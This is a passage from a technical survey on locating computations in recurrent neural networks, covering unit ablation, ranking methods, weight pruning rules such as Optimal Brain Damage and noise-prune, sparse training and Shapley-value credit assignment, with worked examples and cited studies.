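Put the kept units first and the silenced ones second. The update for the kept units, K, then has a separate term for what they receive from the silenced units, S:

```
h_t(K) = f( W_KK h_(t-1)(K) + W_KS h_(t-1)(S) + W_Ki x_t + b_K )
```

Zeroing S deletes the second term. Part of that term varied with the input, because the silenced units received signals from the kept units and sent them back a step later. In a 16-unit network, a signal can take 16 two-step routes between two kept units, one through each unit, and keeping only 4 units removes 12 of them. If the network stored a number by passing it from unit 1 to unit 9 and back, keeping unit 1 without unit 9 erases the number.

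The deleted term also had a constant part, as in a single zero ablation, but here that part is summed over many units. Suppose six silenced units have an average activation of 0.5 and each feeds a kept ReLU unit through a weight of 0.3, so that together they supply 0.9. If the kept unit's total input normally lies between 0.1 and 0.8, removing that 0.9 puts it below zero on every example, and the experiment silences a unit it was supposed to keep.

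Folding the silenced units' means into the bias repairs this second loss. If m_S contains their average activations, the new bias is

```
b_K' = b_K + W_KS m_S
```

and the output scores need the matching constant W_OS m_S, where W_OS holds the silenced units' output weights. This is mean ablation written as a change to the weights. The first step should keep the old bias, since h_0 is zero and the silenced units contributed nothing there. No constant can replace the closed routes, however, because a constant carries nothing about earlier inputs.

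Retraining the kept units might restore performance, but the retention curve would then measure what k units can learn to do rather than what these units do in the network as trained. Even a set of units that played no part in the original computation may learn the task well.

An early study of neurons in recurrent language networks shows how large the difference can be. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a classifier to read each word's part of speech from the activations of an LSTM translation network. They ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier, then kept only the top or bottom of the ranking:

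| Neurons kept (English) | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | n/a |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The bottom tenth of neurons seems useless until retraining, after which it performs respectably. Part of the recovery may reflect how easy the task is, since assigning each word its most common part of speech scores 91.6%. Dalvi and colleagues also masked neurons only at the classifier's input, which left the LSTM's recurrent connections intact and so disrupted the network less than keeping only k units in it would.

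### Searching and ranking

A 16-unit network doesn't need a ranking, because a computer can test all 65,536 subsets in under two hours at a tenth of a second per test. This finds the best set to keep and the most damaging set to remove at every size. A 128-unit network has about 2 × 10^14 sets of exactly ten units, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 700,000 years, so larger networks need a ranking or a guided search.

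| Method | Test passes, 16 units | Test passes, 128 units | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 0 | 0 | ignores how active the unit is |
| Size of activation | 1 | 1 | activity may have no effect |
| Probe weights | 1, plus training a probe | 1, plus training a probe | finds information the network may not use |
| Single-knockout effect | 17 | 129 | units that back each other up score near zero |
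| Greedy removal with re-ranking | 136 | 8,256 | can't reverse an early choice |
| Learned mask | one training run | one training run | depends on the objective and the starting point |
| Every subset | 65,536 | about 3 × 10^38 | cost |

Other rankings use Shapley values or the information that a unit relays from one step to the next.

Ranking by single knockouts fails most visibly when two units do the same job. Each looks harmless to remove, so both land at the bottom. The retention curve then discards both, and performance collapses at a k where one of them would have been enough. Greedy removal avoids this by measuring again after every cut:

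```
start with all units
repeat until none are left:
    test the network without each remaining unit in turn
    permanently silence the unit whose loss hurts least
```

Once the procedure removes the first of the two units, the second becomes important, so the procedure keeps it. Mahdavi and colleagues compared greedy removal with an exhaustive search on artificial systems of ten units, under seven patterns of interaction. Greedy removal found the smallest sufficient set in all 21 runs, while a more elaborate search that removes units in bundles missed it in 11. Removing bundles helped only in larger networks, where a single round of greedy testing used up much of the budget.

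Greedy removal can still keep the wrong units. Suppose unit A alone gives 90% accuracy, units B and C together give 95%, neither B nor C is useful alone, and adding A to the pair changes nothing. Greedy removal discards A first, because accuracy stays at 95% without it. Removing B or C next leaves one useless unit, although A alone would have given 90%. No fixed ranking of the units gives the best set at both sizes, because the best single unit isn't in the best pair.

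#### Activations and weights

Ranking units by activation or weight size takes little compute, but in a ReLU network neither size is a reliable measure of importance by itself. Multiplying a unit's bias and incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, while leaving its connection to itself unchanged, gives a network with exactly the same outputs. The unit's activations are ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, so it moves up one ranking and down the other. The product of activation and outgoing weight stays the same, which makes it a better choice than either factor. A tanh unit can't be rescaled this way because its activation function fixes the scale.

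More refined measures of activity can also rank units badly. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) ranked the units of non-recurrent networks by two measures. The first was entropy, which is highest for a unit that is on for half of the inputs. The second was how much information a unit's on-off state carries about the correct answer. In networks with two hidden layers, silencing the units that scored lowest on either measure did more damage than silencing random units. The second measure did track importance within a single ReLU layer. Both measures tend to be higher in later layers, so ranking units across layers largely sorts them by layer. The same could happen in a recurrent network with stacked layers.

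In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the assumption that large weights are the important ones. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results concern connections, not hidden units. They ranked the weights of three image networks by size and by the accuracy lost when each weight is set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their members, while unrelated rankings would share 10%. However, zeroing one weight in a large network barely changes its accuracy, so the second ranking is noisy and the true overlap may be higher.

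In other experiments, Chen and colleagues found that size does matter for the very largest weights. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest tenth of the weights lowered one network's accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. When they removed the largest tenth and retrained the rest for 20 epochs, accuracy didn't recover. In the two larger networks, they traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and accuracy recovered almost fully when they removed other bands of large weights. Weight size can therefore identify a few critical connections, but it ranks most of the others poorly.

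#### Probes

A probe is a separate classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden units. Units with large weights in the probe rank highest. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) raises two objections to this method. The first is that researchers often test the ranking with the same probe that produced it, which confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. The second, more serious objection is that a network may encode information it never uses.

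The translation networks of Dalvi and colleagues illustrate the second objection. Besides the probe, they tried a ranking that needs no labels. They trained several networks on different data and ranked each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another network, on the theory that independently trained networks all develop the important neurons. Silencing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points, while silencing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons in the probe's order did less damage than using the correlation order, so the neurons most useful for predicting parts of speech weren't the ones that translation depended on most.

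#### Learned masks

Instead of ranking units one by one, a researcher can let gradient descent choose the whole set. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this with the English LSTM in which the knockout scan had found the singular unit 988 and the plural unit 776. The method replaces the hidden state h with

```
h' = (1 - m) h + m b
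```

where m has a 1 for each unit to overwrite and a 0 for each unit to leave alone, and b holds the values to write. Training adjusts both m and b to make the network give the verb in the wrong number, with a penalty on the count of overwritten units and another on changes to its other predictions. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly. During training, the method therefore draws each entry of m from a distribution over the range from 0 to 1 that often lands exactly on either end.

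Overwriting an average of 3.3 of the 1,300 units at every step switched the verb in 99.3% of cases. Overwriting five units at the subject noun only switched it in 88.8%. Checking every set of four units would have taken about 118 billion tests, even before choosing the values to write. Over 25 runs with overwriting at every step, the mask always included unit 776 but included unit 988 in only 44% of runs. It also included units 79 and 498 every time, although the earlier scan had not singled them out.

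This mask selects units to overwrite, not units to keep. Overwriting them with the right values can control the verb, but that doesn't show that the network would fail without them or that they are sufficient on their own. Finding a sufficient set would require an objective that rewards correct answers when every unselected unit is silenced.

### Number and gender in twenty Italian networks

The most thorough removal curves for recurrent language networks come from the Italian study by Lakretz and colleagues. They took one existing LSTM and trained 19 more on the same 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia, changing only the random starting weights. Each network had 1,300 units. Unlike in the English network, no single knockout reduced agreement accuracy to chance. For example, silencing unit 815, the most important unit in the existing network, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural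 subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

They therefore ranked all 1,300 units in each network by the effect of knocking out each one alone, then zeroed the top k together, for k from 1 to 10. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, as in "the boys near the car", average accuracy fell to chance at k = 2. All 20 networks fell to chance with fewer than four units silenced. As k increased further, average accuracy fell to around 10%.

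A network that had only lost track of number would score about 50%. A score of 10% on sentences where a singular noun follows a plural subject means the network chooses the singular verb nine times out of ten, so its remaining units must favour the singular. In all 20 networks, accuracy stayed higher on sentences where a plural noun follows a singular subject. If the remaining units were copying the number of the nearest noun, accuracy should have fallen just as much on those sentences. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the networks default to the singular and use the few specialised units mainly to signal a plural.

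Gender agreement was about as concentrated but had no such default. With three units silenced, accuracy averaged 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 52% for the reverse, and neither fell below chance. But the French networks seemed to treat masculine as the default.

These curves, which cover only removal, show that two or three units out of 1,300 are necessary for agreement across an intervening noun, but not that those units are sufficient. Keeping only those units would probably fail, because an LSTM unit's gates depend on signals from the rest of the network. Without those signals, the gates couldn't control when a number unit stores a number and when it ignores one.

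Current language models spread the same task over more units. Arora and colleagues measured both curves for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, using mean ablation. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each word position, were enough to bring the retention score close to 1 and the removal score close to 0. This agreement between the two curves is much stronger evidence that the set contains most of the mechanism.

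### A failure predicted from the removal curve

If so few units carry grammatical number over a distance, they may be able to hold only one number at a time. Lakretz and colleagues saw that they could test this without silencing any units. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network must hold the number of "boy" until "knows", and meanwhile the number of "farmer" past "fathers" until "watches". If "boy" already occupies the number units, the network should get "watches" wrong whenever the two subjects differ in number.

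Having few units doesn't guarantee this, since two units could each hold one number. Recordings from the existing network made the prediction more plausible. Its top two units both tracked the outer subject, though the second did so less reliably, and the third unit showed no clear long-distance signal.

The experiment used 4,096 Italian sentences of each of four types. Two types had one clause after the other, and two had one clause inside the other. In each pair, the second subject either stood next to its verb or had another noun in between. The human version of the test used 61 native speakers, who read sentences one word at a time and reported errors. In the results below, the two subjects differ in number:

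| Verb tested | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Second verb, one clause after the other | almost no errors | few errors |
| Outer verb, nested clauses | better than chance | fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Inner verb next to its subject | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than on the outer verb |
| Inner verb separated from its subject | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

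The network failed where predicted. Its below-chance score on the last row also fits the proposed mechanism, because the number units still hold the outer subject's number and apply it to the inner verb. When the inner verb is next to its subject, other units that track the most recent noun can often supply the right form. This pattern of errors is better evidence than the removal curve alone, because it comes from an intact network and can't be a side effect of setting units to zero.

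Like the network, people made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. But separating the inner verb from its subject, which made the network fail, didn't significantly increase people's errors. The shared pattern is weak evidence that people rely on a similarly small mechanism, because theories in which readers retrieve the subject from memory at the verb may also predict more trouble with inner verbs.

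## Pruning the recurrent weights

Silencing units shows which units a network needs, but not how they are connected. Suppose a network fails whenever unit 1, 2 or 3 is silenced. Unit 1 may pass a signal to unit 2, which passes it to unit 3, or each unit may send its own part of the answer straight to the readout. Single knockouts give the same result in both cases, but zeroing w_21, the weight from unit 1 to unit 2, makes the network fail if the units form a chain and does no harm if they work separately.

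Cutting connections can also show whether a group of units is nearly isolated. With the group's units, G, listed first and the rest, R, second, the matrix of recurrent weights has four blocks:

```
          from G   from R
to G       W_GG     W_GR
to R       W_RG     W_RR
```

For a group of 4 units out of 16, W_GG has 16 weights, W_GR and W_RG have 48 each, and W_RR has 144. Zeroing W_GR cuts the group off from the other units' signals, while all 16 units keep running and feeding the readout. If performance holds, the group is a subcircuit that works without input from the rest. Zeroing W_RG tests whether the other 12 units depend on the group's signals. Keeping only the group's 4 units is a stricter test than zeroing W_GR because it also removes the other units' contributions to the answer, so a group can fail it and still compute its own part of the answer without their input.

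Like zero ablation, deleting a weight also removes the average signal through the connection, which a change to the receiving unit's bias can restore.

### Magnitude pruning and the scale of a unit

Magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest weights, is the simplest rule for choosing what to delete. It needs no test data, but it doesn't account for the activation each weight multiplies. Deleting w_ij changes unit i's total input by w_ij times unit j's previous activation. A weight of 0.1 from a unit with an activation of 20 contributes 2, while a weight of 1 from a unit with an activation of 0.5 contributes 0.5.

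In a ReLU network, the order of the weights by size is also partly arbitrary, because scaling a unit's bias and incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the outputs unchanged. This holds because max(0, cz) equals c max(0, z) for any positive c. If D is a diagonal matrix with one positive factor d_i for each unit, the rescaled network has

```
W_hh' = D W_hh D^-1     W_hi' = D W_hi     b' = D b     W_oh' = W_oh D^-1
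```

Each recurrent weight w_ij becomes (d_i / d_j) w_ij, which leaves w_ii unchanged. The hidden state starts at zero in both networks, and each update preserves the relation h_t' = D h_t, so the outputs agree at every step.

A two-unit ReLU network without biases shows what this does to pruning. The second version multiplies unit 2's scale by 10:

```
           original            unit 2 rescaled
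W_hh     [ 0.5   0.8 ]        [ 0.5   0.08 ]
         [ 0.2   0.6 ]        [ 2.0   0.6  ]

W_hi     [ 1 ]                [  1 ]
         [ 1 ]                [ 10 ]

W_oh     [ 1     1   ]        [ 1     0.1  ]
```

The original and rescaled networks compute the same function, but magnitude pruning removes a different connection from each. Given the inputs 1 and then 0, the original network reaches the states (1, 1) and (1.3, 0.8), and the rescaled one reaches (1, 10) and (1.3, 8). Both output 2.1. Pruning one recurrent weight removes w_21 from the original network, which lowers its output to 1.9, and w_12 from the rescaled network, which lowers its output to 1.3.

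The remedy is to bring the network into a standard form before ranking. One choice is to rescale every unit so that its typical activation is 1. If s_i is the root-mean-square activation of unit i on the test set, each weight becomes

```
w_ij s_j / s_i
```

Both versions of the example now give about 0.62 for w_12 and 0.26 for w_21, so magnitude pruning deletes w_21 either way. Units that are never active have s_i = 0, and the researcher should remove them first. A different standard form, such as one that equalises the total incoming weight of each unit, could rank the weights differently. Standardising therefore makes the ranking reproducible but doesn't guarantee it is right. Tanh networks don't need this step, because their units have a fixed scale.

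### Small weights inside a loop

A weight can be small by any such standard and still control how long the network retains information. For example, a single linear unit might multiply its value by a fixed self-weight at every step. After 50 steps, about 0.61 of the original signal remains if the self-weight is 0.99, but only about 0.005 if it is 0.90.

A loop through a second unit can make the same difference. Suppose two linear units have these recurrent weights:

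```
[ 0.90   0.09 ]
[ 0.09   0.90 ]
```

If both units start at 1, each keeps 0.90 of its own value and receives 0.09 of the other's, so both shrink by a factor of 0.99 per step and reach 0.61 after 50 steps. Deleting w_12, which is a tenth of the size of the self-weights, makes unit 1 shrink by a factor of 0.90 per step and reach 0.005 after 50 steps. Unit 2 still receives a fading signal from unit 1 and reaches 0.031. After one step, the deletion has only changed unit 1 from 0.99 to 0.90, so a test on short sequences could easily miss the damage. ReLU units behave the same way while they stay above zero.

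Removing a weight can also make activity grow. If inhibition from another unit normally restrains a linear unit with a self-weight of 1.05, cutting that connection lets the linear unit's value grow more than elevenfold in 50 steps. Both kinds of change show up in the eigenvalues of W_hh, which set how fast each pattern of activity grows or fades in a linear network. In the two-unit loop, deleting one small weight lowers the largest eigenvalue from 0.99 to 0.90. Rescaling a ReLU network doesn't alter the eigenvalues, so they are a useful check on any pruned matrix.

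### Second-order rules

A better measure of a weight's importance is how much the error rises without it. In a 16-unit network, a researcher can measure this directly by deleting each of the 256 recurrent weights in turn, which takes 257 passes over the test set. For larger networks, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), estimate the rise from the shape of the error near the trained weights. If each weight u_k changes by δ_k, the error E changes by approximately

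```
sum of g_k δ_k  +  1/2 sum of H_kk δ_k²  +  1/2 sum of H_jk δ_j δ_k  (j ≠ k)
```

where g_k is the slope of the error with respect to weight k, H_kk is its curvature, and H_jk measures how the effects of two weights interact. Deleting a weight means setting δ_k to −u_k.

Three assumptions simplify this. Training has converged, so the slopes are zero. The weights don't interact, so the last sum disappears. Finally, the error is close to quadratic, so higher-order terms don't matter. What remains is the saliency of weight k:

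```
s_k = H_kk u_k² / 2
```

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 has a saliency of 1, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.5 has a saliency of 0.25, so the smaller weight is four times as important. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't affect the saliencies, because making a weight 10 times larger makes its curvature 100 times smaller.

The full procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliencies, retrain and repeat. In a non-recurrent network that read handwritten digits, deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until about 30% of the 2,578 adjustable weights were gone. With retraining, the network performed about as well as before after losing 60% of them.

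The no-interaction assumption is riskier in a recurrent network, where the same weight acts at every step. Le Cun and colleagues handle a weight that acts in several places by adding up its curvature at each one. For a recurrent weight that acts at ten steps, this sum includes ten terms and omits the 90 that describe how a change at one step alters the effect of a change at another. The omitted terms describe how errors build up over a sequence.

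Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), keep the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and adjusts all the others to limit the damage. The remaining damage from deleting weight q is

```
L_q = w_q² / ( 2 [H^-1]_qq )
```

where H^-1 is the inverse of the full matrix of second derivatives. Suppose two weights do nearly the same job, with curvatures of 1 and an interaction of 0.9, and the first weight is 1. Optimal brain damage gives it a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes it, raises the second weight by 0.9 and expects a loss of only 0.095.

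The smallest network used to test Optimal Brain Surgeon had nine weights and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning, optimal brain damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining didn't restore this ability in the other two. However, Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the surviving weights, which makes it less suitable for locating a computation, because the pruned network may do the task in a way that the original didn't.

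### Early pruning of recurrent networks

This problem affects the first studies of pruned recurrent networks, most of which aimed to improve performance on new data. In *Pruning recurrent neural networks for improved generalization performance*, Giles and Omlin (1994) trained networks to decide whether strings of symbols obeyed a regular grammar, a set of rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. One was a random 10-state grammar, and the other was an 8-state grammar that depended on parity (whether counts were odd or even). Pruning and retraining improved the networks' answers on new strings, and the rules extracted from the pruned networks matched the true grammar more closely. In a conference paper with the same title, Omlin and Giles (1994) added a 64-state machine and found that pruning generally helped more than weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

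The extracted rules may be a product of the retraining, however, and not of the original networks.

Pedersen and Hansen, in *Recurrent Networks* (1994), applied Optimal Brain Surgeon to a network with four hidden units that predicted sunspot numbers. The network received four successive values at each step, but pruning removed three of these inputs, so the pruned network had to keep earlier values in its recurrent connections. After a single pulse, its output took about 12 steps to settle, roughly the length of the sunspot cycle, so four units can evidently hold a memory that long. But pruning also adjusted the remaining weights as it removed the inputs, so the original network may have relied more on those inputs.

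Castellano, Fanelli and Pelillo removed whole units instead in *Iterative pruning in second-order recurrent neural networks* (1995). They knew of only one earlier attempt at pruning recurrent networks, by Giles and Omlin. After each removal, they adjusted the remaining weights to keep every other unit's total input as close as possible to its old value. The task was to accept strings made up entirely of 1s, which requires remembering only whether a 0 has appeared. Networks with 12 hidden units still classified every test string correctly after pruning to 4. Networks that started with 5 or 3 units failed to learn the task within 500 passes through the training data, which suggests that a network can need more units to learn a task than to perform it.

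### Noise-prune

Second-order rules need the derivatives of an error, and usually a task to define it. Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, propose a rule that uses only the weights and the network's response to random noise. Their rule, noise-prune, works as follows:

```
run the network with random noise added to every unit
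compute C, the covariance matrix of the units' activity
for each weight w_ij:
    if w_ij > 0:  p_ij = K w_ij   ( C_ii + C_jj - 2 C_ij )
    if w_ij < 0:  p_ij = K |w_ij| ( C_ii + C_jj + 2 C_ij )
    if p_ij > 1, set it to 1
    with probability p_ij, replace w_ij by w_ij / p_ij
    otherwise, set w_ij to 0
```

Here C_ii is the variance of unit i's activity and C_ij is the covariance of units i and j. The constant K sets how many connections survive overall.

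For a positive weight, the bracket is the variance of the difference between the two units' activities, which is small if they rise and fall together. Strong correlation suggests that signals also reach both units by other routes, so the direct connection is probably redundant. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5, both units have a variance of 1, and K is 1. If their covariance is 0.9, the connection survives with a probability of 0.1, and if it survives, its weight rises to 5. If their covariance is 0, the connection always survives and keeps its weight. In both cases the average weight over many runs is 0.5.

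Moore and Chaudhuri illustrate the rule with three dense clusters of neurons and a few links between clusters. Neurons in the same cluster fluctuate together, so most connections within a cluster get low probabilities of being kept, while the sparse links between clusters get high ones. Magnitude pruning removes the weakest connections first, so if the links between two groups are weak, it can make the groups look isolated when they aren't.

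Noise-prune provably preserves all the eigenvalues to within a small fraction for linear networks and some ReLU networks. The proof requires that the connections between each pair of units are equal in both directions and that each unit's own decay outweighs its connections to others. Trained networks rarely meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to determine how useful noise-prune is for them.

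Senthil and Chaudhuri ran that experiment in August 2026. They trained 24 tanh networks with 512 hidden units, three for each of eight tasks from Mod-Cog, a collection of tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. In most of the eight tasks, the network sees two stimuli separated by a delay, chooses between them or compares them, and then produces a timed sequence of responses. They left out simpler tasks that networks could do without recurrent connections or that were trivial for networks this large, because any pruning rule would look good on those.

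The networks had no self-connections, which left 261,632 recurrent weights in each. They removed between 10% and 80% of these weights in a single pass, with no retraining. The comparison included a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon that tries to preserve the network's activity instead of its task score. The table gives the average share of above-chance performance that remained:

| Weights removed | Random | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Surgeon | Noise-prune, scores only | Noise-prune |
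|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | none | 72% | 92% | 86% | 94% |
| 60% | none | 35% | 70% | 54% | 81% |
| 70% | none | 10% | 31% | 23% | 56% |
| 80% | none | none | 4% | 5% | 31% |

Removing a random 10% of the weights did more harm than removing the 50% with the smallest magnitude. A weight's magnitude therefore helps indicate whether the connection matters, at least in tanh networks. Magnitude pruning worked well up to about 40%, but performance dropped quickly beyond that.

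The "scores only" column is the most relevant for locating a computation. This method keeps the connections with the highest noise-prune scores and doesn't change their weights, so it leaves a part of the original network. It beats magnitude pruning at 50% and above, but by much less than the full rule does. The full rule increases the surviving weights, typically by a factor of 2.3 when 70% of the weights are gone, and in a few cases by factors in the hundreds. A network changed this much can keep the original's performance without showing which connections produced it.

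In another comparison, magnitude pruning did almost as well as noise-prune when weight size set the survival probabilities and the surviving connections were strengthened. Most of noise-prune's advantage over ordinary magnitude pruning therefore comes from sampling and strengthening, not from better identifying which connections matter. The strengthening has to be specific to each connection. Multiplying all the survivors of magnitude pruning by one common factor, chosen to restore the total strength, roughly halved the average performance. Survival is partly random, so a second run keeps a different set of connections, and no single run can establish that a particular connection is necessary.

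Strengthening weights can also destabilise a network. Senthil and Chaudhuri tracked the largest real part among the recurrent matrix's eigenvalues. In their networks, small disturbances around the resting state grow if this number is above 1. It averaged 1.09 before pruning, and noise-prune raised it by 1.00 when removing 80% of the weights. Limiting each weight's growth to a factor of 3.7 nearly halved the rise and improved performance, from 81% to 88% with 60% of the weights removed. Magnitude pruning lowered the number, which is consistent with it removing weak connections that had helped to sustain activity.

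### Training for sparsity

Researchers can train a network to have few connections from the start instead of pruning an ordinary one. Small recurrent networks trained with a penalty on every nonzero weight can lose more than 90% of their weights and become simple enough to read as logic diagrams. This works best with an activation function that lets a single unit compute a logic gate, including some, such as "equal", that no single ReLU or tanh unit can compute.

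One such network learned to repeat the sequence −1, −1, 1 with only two stored values, a and b, each either true or false. At every step it follows three rules:

```
output = b
new a  = (a equals b)
new b  = not a
```

Starting with a true and b false, the pair changes to (false, false), then (true, true), then back to (true, false). The outputs are false, false and true, which stand for −1, −1 and 1. Knockouts could show only that the network needs both values, as any cycle of three states does. The connections show how the values are updated, with b depending only on a, and a depending on both.

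In a harder task, the network had to apply one of four logic gates to two inputs and switch gates on command. The resulting diagram had two fairly distinct parts, one that kept track of the current gate and one that combined that information with the inputs. The second part contained units with six incoming connections and remained hard to follow.

These networks solved their simpler tasks within minutes, but their diagrams became readable only after thousands more rounds of training, with the error already close to zero. The first working solutions were therefore less readable than the later ones. Pruning an ordinary network right after it learns a task may not produce a readable diagram, because the network may not have a readable solution.

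OpenAI has applied the idea to transformers, which aren't recurrent. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code and zeroed all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with all the others held at their mean values.

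These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark had 12 components and 9 connections. One component detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later part of the model copies that information to the end of the string. Removing only the circuits from the sparse models severely damaged performance, so the components were necessary as well as sufficient.

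A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the unpruned model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction.

At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens the model's predictions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

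A small circuit in a sparse model also doesn't prove that an ordinary model works the same way. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, along with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

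## Redundant and interacting units

A network with four units, a, b, c and d, is enough to show how units that can replace each other mislead a ranking by single knockouts. Suppose its performance is 1 if c runs together with a or b (or both), and 0 otherwise. Unit d does nothing. Single knockouts give these results:

| Unit silenced | Units still running | Performance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | 1 | 0 |
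| b | a, c, d | 1 | 0 |
| c | a, b, d | 0 | 1 |
| d | a, b, c | 1 | 0 |

The scan identifies c but gives a and b the same score as the useless d. A researcher who wants to keep the top two units takes c and must choose among the other three. Choosing d gives a performance of 0, although c with either a or b would have given 1. In a real network, sampling noise would break the tie, so the wrong choice would appear to be supported by a measured difference between the units.

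Silencing pairs solves the problem here, because performance falls to 0 without a and b but stays at 1 without a and d. With three interchangeable units, however, only silencing all three would reveal their shared function. A 16-unit network has 120 pairs, 560 triples and 1,820 sets of four, and a researcher who tests them all still needs a way to turn the results into a score for each unit.

### Sharing the credit

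In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earn together. Here the players are the units, and v(S) is the performance when only the units in group S run. The calculation starts with every unit silent and restores them one at a time in some order. Each unit gets credit for the change in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

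Unit d never changes the performance, so only the order of the other three matters:

| Order of return | Unit that raises performance from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| a, c, b | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| b, c, a | c |
| c, a, b | a |
| c, b, a | b |

Unit c gets the credit in four of the six orders, and a and b in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for c, 1/6 each for a and b, and 0 for d. The top two units are now c and either a or b, and either pair works.

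For n units, the general formula is

```
φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of

      |S|! (n - |S| - 1)!
      -------------------  ×  ( v(S with i) - v(S) )
              n!
```

where |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S return before unit i. For unit a, the difference in brackets is 1 only when S is {c} or {c, d}. Each of these has a weight of 2/24, which again gives 1/6.

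*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* explains that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit among units that has four properties. The values add up to the network's gain in performance over the same network with every unit silent. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit that never changes the performance gets zero. If one score is the sum of two others, each unit's value for it is the sum of its values for those two. This last property is useful when a test scores each sentence type separately, because a unit's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the separate types, weighted by how common they are.

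A fair division of credit can be a poor guide to pruning. Suppose any one of ten interchangeable units is enough to supply 0.9 of the performance, and an eleventh unit independently supplies the other 0.1. The ten split the credit for their 0.9 equally and get 0.09 each, so the eleventh ranks first with 0.1. Keeping only the top-ranked unit then preserves 0.1 of the performance, while keeping any one of the other ten would preserve 0.9.

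The exact calculation needs v(S) for every set, which is feasible for 16 units but not for 128. Sampling random orders gives an estimate:

```
test the network with every unit silent
set total_i = 0 for every unit i
repeat m times:
    put the units in a random order
    start with every unit silent
    for each unit i in that order:
        restore unit i and test the network
        add the change in performance to total_i
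estimate for unit i = total_i / m
```

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled orders. In the four-unit example, c's credit in a random order is either 0 or 1, so an estimate of its value of 2/3 from 1,000 orders would have a standard error of about 0.015. For a 128-unit network, 1,000 orders would take about 128,000 test passes. The running time depends mostly on how long each test takes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* also sampled 1,000 orders for the 256 expert subnetworks of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

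### Telling redundancy from cooperation

Two units can each have a Shapley value of 1/2 either because each is enough by itself or because the task needs both. Removal and retention curves distinguish these cases for a whole ranking, but a separate measure is needed to identify the particular units involved.

Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, define the interaction of units i and j as

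```
I_ij =   value of i and j when they return together as one unit
       - value of i when j is always silent
       - value of j when i is always silent
```

where each "value" is a Shapley value. A negative interaction means that the two units overlap, and a positive one means that they achieve more together than separately. Three two-unit networks show the range:

| How the two units combine | Shapley values | Interaction |
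|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| The task needs both | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 |

In the four-unit network, units a and b have an interaction of 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2. Units a and c have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 1/2 = +1/2, because a is useless without c, while c can still work with b. The same holds for b and c. Unit d does not interact with any other unit. The pairwise values therefore show that a and b can replace each other and that both depend on c, which the single values do not show.

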